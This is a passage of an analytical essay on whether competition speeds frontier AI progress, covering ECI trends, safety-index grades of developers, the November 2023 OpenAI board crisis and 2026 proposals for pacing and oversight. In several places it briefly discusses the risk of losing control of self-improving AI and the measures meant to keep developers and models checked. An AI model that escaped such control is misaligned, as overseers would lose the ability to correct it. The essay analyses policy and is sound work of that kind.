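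It may have had more effect on what OpenAI gave away. Days after the post, Altman said OpenAI was on the wrong side of history and needed a new open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored one point higher than R1. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b, without publishing its weights.

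### The code red of December 2025

On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost three points higher than OpenAI's best model. Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December, as Google had done over ChatGPT three years earlier. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he told staff to put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the code red.

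OpenAI had reason to worry about Google. In *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported that Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million, while visits to ChatGPT had dipped in November. A former OpenAI researcher told them that losing to Google in raw performance would destroy OpenAI's business of selling access to its models.

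But OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3. In the memo itself, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week. Kahn (2025) notes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that early customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI had finished it before the memo. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the model's training data stopped at 31 August, eleven weeks before Gemini 3 came out.

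It is less clear whether Gemini 3 changed GPT-5.2's release date. BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week* cites a Verge report that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December and brought it forward because of competitors. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve it, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* (Bellan, 2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not why the model came out that week. She also denied that OpenAI had rushed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). OpenAI was facing lawsuits and criticism over rushing unsafe models to market, so it had a strong reason to deny rushing this one.

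Even if The Verge was right, GPT-5.2's release moved by at most 20 days. At the ECI's usual pace of 14 points a year, 20 days of progress is less than one point. Hall contrasted the three months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 with the wait of less than a month for GPT-5.2 in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following 'code red' declaration*. But GPT-5.1 had not improved on OpenAI's best score, which GPT-5 Pro had set. GPT-5.2 came 65 days after GPT-5 Pro, a slightly longer gap than the previous one between record-setting models.

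The code red may even have slowed some of OpenAI's research. It delayed work on autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on AGI and on the company's video generator. OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, but it had declared others before, as its research chief, Mark Chen, confirmed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). If a company keeps interrupting long-term work to answer its rivals, competition could speed up its releases while slowing its research.

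### Why a monopolist might innovate less

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic argument that competition encourages innovation. Suppose Alder is the only company with a good model and earns $10 billion a year from it. A better model would earn $13 billion a year. Alder would gain only $3 billion a year by building it, because most of its sales would replace sales of the old one. A newcomer that took the whole market with the same model would gain the full $13 billion.

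Arrow's monopolist has no rival that might innovate first. If Birch is about to build the better model, which would leave Alder with $1 billion a year, Alder gains $12 billion by building it first. Gilbert and Newbery made this point in a 1982 paper on why monopolists buy patents to keep competitors out. Their case fits OpenAI's behaviour in December 2025 better than Arrow's does.

Arrow's case is closer to Google's position in 2022, when Google had search advertising to protect. That case may also help explain why OpenAI, with no close rival, took almost 13 months to release a model that scored higher than GPT-4, though GPT-4 may just have been hard to improve on.

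In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) compared British industries between 1973 and 1994 and found that innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further. They measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, giving more weight to frequently cited patents.

They explained this by the distance between companies. When two companies are level, tougher competition leaves both with thin profits, so each has a strong reason to get ahead. A company that is far behind must draw level first, and tough competition makes being level less profitable, so it may give up. As competition increases, more industries end up with one leader and discouraged followers, and innovation falls.

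In AI, this theory would predict a hard race between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are nearly level, and less effort from companies well behind them. It is hard to tell which side of the peak the industry is on. Profit margins are a poor measure of competition when investors are paying for growth and a company like OpenAI loses more than its revenue in a quarter. The pattern also didn't appear when Hashmi (2013) repeated the analysis with American companies, where innovation fell slightly as competition rose.

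Computer processors are a closer comparison, since two companies competed for years to make the most powerful ones. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Goettler and Gordon built a model of that market from data on prices, sales and quality. They estimated that processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD, although customers would have paid much more. This is partly because processors last for years, so even a monopolist has to make better ones to get people to upgrade. Most AI customers pay by the month or by use, and a monopolist could keep charging them for the same model, so competition probably matters more in AI than it did for processors.

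### More money and ideas, but divided resources

Several companies can raise more money than one. Investors who missed buying into OpenAI could put money into Anthropic, and the fear of being overtaken helps each company justify a bigger budget. But in the short run, chip factories can make only so many advanced chips, so another company with billions to spend partly drives up chip prices and takes chips from the others. Competition also pushes down the prices developers can charge, which could eventually make investors less willing to fund them.

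Separate companies try different ideas. If each of three has an independent 30% chance of finding an important improvement in a given year, the chance that at least one finds it is 66%. One large company could also run three projects, but its managers might reject an unfashionable idea in all three. Google's Gemini 3 may be an example. Many people in the industry thought that better pretraining could add little more, but Google's researchers found substantial gains in it. Competitive pressure alone doesn't make research succeed, though. OpenAI had good reason to want the same gains, but Kahn and colleagues heard rumours that many of its large pretraining runs in 2025 had produced nothing better than before.

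But competitors also duplicate much of each other's work. Suppose four equal companies each pretrain a similar model. If one company had all their chips, it could use four times as much compute, which is two doublings. The Institute for Progress's estimate for China implies a little over three months of progress per doubling, so the combined company would be about six and a half months ahead. This would be a one-time gain, so if competition made progress even 25% faster, the separate companies would catch up in a little over two years.

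Competition also spreads researchers across more companies. Goldman reports that by December 2025, dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded. In July 2026 Thinking Machines' best model scored 150 on the ECI, a level OpenAI had reached with GPT-5 eleven months earlier. Some of those researchers might have advanced the frontier more if they had stayed. But people who change jobs take ideas with them, which spares their new employers some of the duplicated work that secrecy causes, as it did with o1.

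Nobody knows how large these effects are, so theory can't settle which are larger. Most economic models of an AI race predict that more companies make the race faster, but they generally leave out much of the waste and assume that companies choose how fast to go.

### Has progress become faster?

Epoch AI tested whether the top ECI score began rising at a different rate between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted the scores of the 17 models that set a new record in that period, first with a single straight line and then with two lines that meet at a bend. The best fit had a bend on 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is the often-quoted acceleration of about 90%.

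The acceleration is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. When Epoch randomly resampled its set of models many times, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the estimated start of the acceleration ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. By one standard test of fit, two trend lines fit the data better than a single line in 90% of the samples.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used more kinds of curve and three other measures. Progress had also sped up on METR's measure of task length and on a set of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem without outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for that kind of test, although it also had only about a year of earlier results to compare. The measures that showed faster progress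 mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so progress in other work may have changed less.

Part of the increase could come from more frequent releases, because gains show up sooner. Epoch checked for this by drawing a smooth line between record-setting models and still found the acceleration.

Earlier release of finished models, a more serious possibility, can explain only a little of the public score's faster rise. It would make the score rise faster even if development did not speed up. But between April 2024 and December 2025, the score gained about 17 months more progress than it would have at the old pace. For earlier release to account for that, companies would have had to cut the time they held finished models by 17 months. OpenAI had held even GPT-4 for only about seven months, so capability itself must have advanced faster.

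### Explanations other than competition

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate to explain why scores began rising faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, and they caused a jump, with Epoch's two trend lines almost five points apart on the day of the release. A method that allows a bend but no jump has to start the steeper line earlier, which could explain why the bend appears in April 2024, five months before the release. Extended backwards, Epoch's line for reasoning models crosses the line for other models in about February 2024.

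Reasoning may not be the whole explanation, though. Among models that Epoch doesn't count as reasoning models, the top score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year it rose by 11 points. This faster progress began when Anthropic first overtook OpenAI, as one would expect if competition were responsible. But GPT-4's score could be four or five points too high or too low, so the contrast between the two years may be much smaller. GPT-4 may also have been unusually far ahead of its time, and ordinary progress may have taken a year to catch up.

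Computing power grew throughout this period, and developers moved a much larger share of it into reinforcement learning. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that the shift may be a temporary boost. A company can increase its spending on a method many times over when it starts from very little, but not once the method takes up most of its budget.

AI systems might also be speeding up the research that improves them. This can't explain the acceleration in 2024, since Popst dates it to at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help. It better explains late 2026, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. According to Globaia, METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive,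 but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Whether the number of rivals rose depends on which companies count as rivals. The table shows how many companies, including the leader, had a model close to the top score, based on Epoch's scores.

| Date | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | 2 | 6 |
| 31 December 2024 | 1 | 4 |
| 31 December 2025 | 2 | 6 |
| 13 August 2026 | 2 | 8 |

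At the end of 2024, soon after the acceleration began, no company was within five points of OpenAI. The number of companies within ten points then doubled, while the top score rose at a steady rate. This makes it hard to argue that each additional rival speeds up progress at the frontier. Competition between the top two or three companies could still matter a lot, and so could the threat from companies further behind but growing fast.

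The ECI can't separate these explanations because it is one series with one clear change of pace. Several new methods, a large shift in computing power and the end of OpenAI's long lead all came within about a year, and any of them, or a combination, could explain the change.

Competition may not be a separate cause from computing power and reasoning methods. A company might buy more chips or adopt those methods because it is afraid of a rival. If researchers compared only companies with equal computing power, they would leave out one of the main ways competition could speed up progress. But if they ignored computing power, they would credit competition with growth that might have happened anyway.

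### A better comparison

A better test would follow several companies before and after a rival surprised them. The releases of R1 and Gemini 3 are good candidates because each affected some companies more than others. Gemini 3 threatened OpenAI's main business, so researchers could compare OpenAI with a developer that had less to lose. If competition speeds up capability, OpenAI should have started larger training runs, moved staff into research or made faster internal progress over the following year, and the other developer should have changed less.

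This would require records that companies don't publish, such as when they planned and started each training run, how much compute it used and when the model first reached a given score in internal tests. Researchers would also need records from before the surprise, to check that the companies had been improving at similar rates. A single episode would be weak evidence, because the affected company might have been about to make a breakthrough anyway. With a dozen episodes, and some in which a rival unexpectedly fell behind, researchers could tell the effect of competition from luck.

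## Would a different leader behave differently?

In July 2026 Google, Meta and xAI were almost equal in capability, and the best model from each scored about 154 or 155 on the ECI. That summer, outside experts graded their safety practices on a scale where 4 is an A and 0 is a fail, and gave Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. If incentives alone determined how companies behave, companies so evenly matched would take much the same precautions. Money could explain part of the difference, since Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising and xAI can't, but it doesn't explain the gap between Google and Meta.

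### Grading the developers

The grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from published documents and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside specialists then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows these scores beside those from the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and *AI Safety Index* (2025).

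| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | – | – | 0.33 |

If Anthropic dropped out and OpenAI took the lead, the leader's score would fall by 0.38 points, about the difference between a B− and a C+. If the top three all dropped out, the next leader would probably come from a group that scored 1.32 or less, or be a company the panel hasn't graded. Moonshot, which ranked next after Anthropic and OpenAI on the ECI that July, isn't in the index.

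The differences have narrowed between some companies and widened between others. OpenAI closed more than half of its gap with Anthropic during 2025, and that gap has hardly changed since. The average gap between the three leaders and the group of Meta, Z.ai and xAI grew from 0.83 points in 2024 to 1.22 in 2025 and 1.37 in 2026.

These trends are rough, because the indicators and the panel changed between editions. How much a company discloses also greatly affects its score. Meta answered the survey in 2026 but not in 2025, and its score rose. xAI did the opposite, and its score fell, although the reviewers also failed it over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing reward companies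 for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the method doesn't suit a developer of open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

A second comparison, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives a rather different picture. It grades companies only on what they disclose, including how they build their models. OpenAI, Google and xAI all scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The five developers of open-weight models did better on average than the eight that keep their weights private, though three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were in the bottom half. A company could do well on this index and still release a dangerous model, but the index shows that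 the order of the companies depends on what the graders count.

#### Where the leaders are alike

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ most in governance, where the Future of Life Institute's panel gave them a B, a C and a C− respectively. All three got a C+ in risk assessment, and they got a D+, a D+ and a D for their plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. None of the nine companies had run a trial with people to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone cause serious harm. Almost none had let a fully independent body review its safety tests. Meta has joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in weakening or dropping its promise to pause if a model became too dangerous.

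So the leaders resemble one another most in the precautions that could delay or stop a model, as you would expect if competition limited the precautions any company could take. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said in 2024 that, without independent oversight, companies were "unable to resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners on safety". But the marks for controlling superhuman AI may also be low because nobody knows how to do it yet. A company without rivals might not know either.

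### Do safety reports appear at launch?

A safety report is most useful if it is published when the model comes out, because customers and outside researchers can then see what the developer tested before they rely on the model. In 2025, companies differed in what they published and when. Anthropic published a long report, known as a system card, with each major model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a short first report on it in mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a report about six weeks later. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described no tests for dangerous capabilities.

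Differences in how promptly companies report on new models should now shrink among those operating in the United States. California's SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, also requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. If every company publishes on time because it has to, punctuality will be weak evidence of how careful a company is.

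The reports can still differ in content. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the California law requires. It promised to give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI then left those tiers out of its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control.

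This is a critic's accusation, and the missing tiers don't mean that OpenAI skipped the underlying tests. Either way, OpenAI has little financial reason to worry about the law, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount the company earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Most Chinese developers have not published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. According to the Future of Life Institute, that was still true in mid-2026. These developers operate under Chinese regulations that partly take the place of voluntary policies, so the lack of a framework is weaker evidence of carelessness than it would be for a developer in California. But if one of them took the lead, outsiders would know much less about what it had tested and when it would stop.

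### Companies founded as counterweights

Several people have already tried to change how the leader behaves by founding a competitor. In May 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. That December, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that would work for the benefit of humanity, with no need to make money for shareholders. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project and help it if that project came close to building AGI first.

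OpenAI soon found that donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than seven years after its founding, and Google, the company it was supposed to counterbalance, declared a "code red."

In early 2021 former OpenAI employees led by Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with a stronger emphasis on safety. It held back its first chatbot in 2022. By spring 2023 it was telling potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter calling for a pause. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started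 Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

The structural argument explains much of this history. People who distrusted the leader needed a frontier model to have any influence, building one required billions of dollars, and investors wanted a company that could win. But the newcomers also changed the race. Google had a chatbot in 2022 and was in no hurry to release it. If OpenAI's founders had never started the company, some of them would probably have worked at Google, and the rush to release chatbots might have begun a year or more later. A founder who expects a new company to make the race safer also has to consider that it could speed the race up.

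### Five days at OpenAI in November 2023

Replacing the chief executive would avoid adding a competitor. The best-known attempt at a leading developer was at OpenAI, and it failed within a week.

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The four directors who made the decision were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

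Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to bring Altman back. Late on Sunday, the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear had said two months earlier that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, he would like it to slow to one or two. Hours later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

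On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

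The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together without him. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. Nadella said that week that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, it could probably have rebuilt OpenAI's capability under another name. Altman would then have been leading the same people towards the same goal, for an owner with far more money.

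This supports the structural argument because money and computing power made it very hard for a board to change direction, even with a chief executive who wanted to slow down. But it also weakens the argument, because employees would have had little reason to threaten to leave over the loss of a chief executive if chief executives were interchangeable. Some employees may have cared less about Altman than about their shares, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff stock that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Business Insider later reported that some had felt pressure to sign the letter and had not wanted to work for Microsoft.

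The episode can't show how OpenAI would have behaved under a different leader, because Shear had the job for about two days. It also isn't a clear case of a cautious board opposing a reckless executive. Shear said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

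The lasting change was to the board, where McCauley, Toner and Sutskever lost their seats. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, who led safety research with him. If the directors had won, Sutskever and Leike might have had more influence over the following models, but it is unclear how much they could have changed while Google and Anthropic were catching up.

### When a leading scientist dies

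OpenAI's staff never had to manage without Altman for long, but scientific fields often lose a dominant figure, and economists have studied what happens next. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared the small research fields these scientists had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists survived. Early deaths are mostly unrelated to how a field is developing, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than anything available for AI companies.

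After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published much less in the field. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, enough to make up for the loss. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that the stars had used control of funding to keep newcomers out. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They also entered less readily when the star's associates still controlled journals and grants or formed a close-knit group.

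In the terms used for Alder and Birch, other researchers replaced the star's output but not the star's conduct, because they did the work differently. A star's death also hurt close collaborators most, which suggests that a company that closely follows the leader would suffer more from the leader's loss than one with its own approach.

The comparison with biology is limited because an AI company's rivals could take over its chips, and because entering a small field of biology costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier model does. Most AI companies are also already pursuing a similar method, so the end of one might not make room for a neglected idea. If it did, that idea could be safer or more dangerous.

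### Does "someone else would do it" justify taking part?

The fact that a rival would build the same technology doesn't necessarily justify a company in building it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover analysed this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else will take it if he refuses. Glover thought this can be a good defence for someone who judges actions by their consequences, but only if the outcome really would be the same. People who use it tend to overlook side effects. For instance, taking the job may make it easier for the next scientist to do so, and refusing may encourage others to refuse.

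They also tend to treat small differences as no difference. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even if the share is too small to notice. The same is true of a company that adds slightly to the risk of a catastrophe.

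Other people reject the defence whatever the consequences. Glover discusses a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which accepts that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Two years before Glover's discussion, Bernard Williams described a similar case. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, learns that if he turns down a job developing them, it will go to a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought a theory that simply tells George to take the job leaves out something important about his integrity. Glover was less sympathetic to refusing to take part in wrongdoing if the refusal left everyone else worse off.

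Anthropic's defence is close to the one George's colleagues might offer him. In the constitution it wrote for Claude, the company calls its position a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic also says that some safety research requires the most capable models, and that a company at the frontier has more influence over laws and industry standards. So it is claiming that someone else would do the job worse, which is a stronger claim than that someone else would do it.

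#### A worked sum

That claim depends on three quantities, and it is possible to write them as a sum:

benefit of staying = q × (risk under the rival − risk under this firm) − risk added by a faster race.

Here q is the chance that the firm, rather than a rival, builds the system on which the outcome depends. (In the two-player game, q stood for the risk of catastrophe.) Suppose q is 0.3, roughly the chance for one of three equal companies, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a rival builds the system and 15% if this firm does. By staying in the race, the firm lowers the overall risk by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. But if its presence also speeds up the race and this adds 2 points, staying raises the risk on balance by half a point, from 20% to 20.5%.

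If a catastrophe killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, half a percentage point of risk would amount to 40 million expected deaths, so it isn't negligible in the way that the theft of a single bean is in Glover's example.

These numbers are not estimates. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much added risk a firm's greater care could offset under other assumptions.

| How much safer the firm is than its rival | q = 0.1 | q = 0.3 | q = 0.6 |
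|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 3 | 6 |

#### How likely is the firm to matter?

Defenders of Anthropic can point out that it has been at or near the top of the ECI for much of 2026, so q could well be above 0.3. Critics can reply that the lead has changed hands too often for any company to count on having it at the decisive moment. Both arguments may be too narrow, because a firm can also affect the risk by changing what its rivals do. Suppose Anthropic's published research and example lower the risk from each rival's system by one point. A rival builds the decisive system in 70% of cases, so the average reduction is 0.7 points. The total benefit is then 2.2 points, slightly more than the 2 points of added risk, so staying becomes the better choice.

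One developer's example can strengthen or weaken safety practices at others. Other developers published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic "undermined safety frameworks across the board" when it withdrew its promise to pause.

#### How much safer is it?

Anthropic's first place in the index, its delay of Mythos and its postponed training run suggest that it is somewhat more careful than its rivals. But nobody can convert a difference of 0.38 in an average grade into percentage points of risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer complained that companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Several reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing towards AI that improves itself and risking an irreversible loss of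 control.

The difference could also disappear in a close finish, when it matters most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two companies that are almost level both cut their precautions, however careful they would like to be. Anthropic's good behaviour so far is therefore weak evidence of how it would act if a rival were almost level.

Founders' past predictions are another reason to doubt any company's own estimate. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, Anthropic's thought they would be safer than OpenAI, and Musk thought xAI would be safer than all of them. They can't all have been right. If each founder overestimates how careful the new company will be, they will all conclude that they should join, and their companies will intensify the race without bringing much of the extra care that was meant to justify joining it.

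#### How much does it speed up the race?

Even Amodei accepts that Anthropic's lead speeds up the field, but it is unclear by how much. In Gan's model, adding a third equal company raises the chance of catastrophe by about 20 percentage points, ten times the figure in the worked sum. But Gan assumed the race was already very dangerous, and the increase would be much smaller in a safer one. A defender could add that the frontier advanced at a steady pace in 2025 even as more companies came close to it.

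The answer also depends on timing. Before 2021, Anthropic's founders could have avoided adding a competitor by not starting the company. By late 2026, investors had funded rivals in response to its success, and those rivals would compete for its chips and staff if it closed. Leaving would therefore undo only part of the acceleration that joining had caused. One can consistently think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be another. But the same reasoning would excuse any company that made the race worse and then stayed because leaving would not fully undo the harm, so it is a poor argument for founding another one.

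## Could all developers be slowed at once?

A company that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, but a limit on all of them would leave their relative positions mostly unchanged. So if competition drives the race, a common rule should slow the race even if one company's restraint would not. In 2026, companies and the US government tried or proposed several measures that would cover the whole industry, or at least the American companies in it.

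| Measure | Does it limit speed? | Whom does it bind? | Who could spot a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, from September | No | Companies that volunteer | The evaluators, if they are free to publish |
| White House Accord, 29 September | No | Six companies, but not legally | Outside auditors |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 30 November | Slightly | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's proposed law, 30 November | Yes | Every frontier developer under US law | Embedded evaluators and official testers |
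| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | Yes, at least in pretraining | Developers that agree to them | OpenAI has not named anyone |

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's first offer to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it in June as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a little harsh, since in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the others will, a conditional promise gives each side the assurance it wants. But the offer included no way to check that the others had slowed down.

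In July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can pressure their companies but can't commit them to anything, so the letter wasn't binding.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) quotes his appeal that "we owe it to humanity to try". In the first step of his plan, companies would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. In the second, democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI. In the third, the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman said he agreed on the need for pacing and promised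 that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

Anthropic has since acted on its promise. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it agreed in October to an assessment by METR, which published findings in November on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. The company's 30 November statement on shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, doesn't mention embedded evaluators.

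Evaluators who work inside a company and have access to its systems can see when a training run starts and what the company uses a new model for. This doesn't slow the company down, but it could make a later speed limit workable, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. For now, the companies decide which evaluators to admit and can presumably end the arrangement.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as self-regulation with four layers of oversight and reports that Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also recommends steps similar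 to his embedded evaluators.

The Accord covers the main American developers but none of the Chinese ones. A company that broke it would face no fine, though it might hesitate to anger a government that had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models only three days after their launch. This pressure could make companies take the audits seriously, but the Accord sets no speed limit to enforce, which is why Gan concludes that it won't slow the race.

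It may be more useful for negotiating one. The signatories agreed to develop shared standards and best practices, and Altman has suggested discussing OpenAI's proposed capability limits as part of that work.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a five-part law. Lifland (2026) quotes the main clauses in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block training, internal use and public releases through a set procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

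The fourth part is a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer. The fifth, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

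Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime, with an exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. This is a weakness, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it a better research assistant.

#### How much time would it buy?

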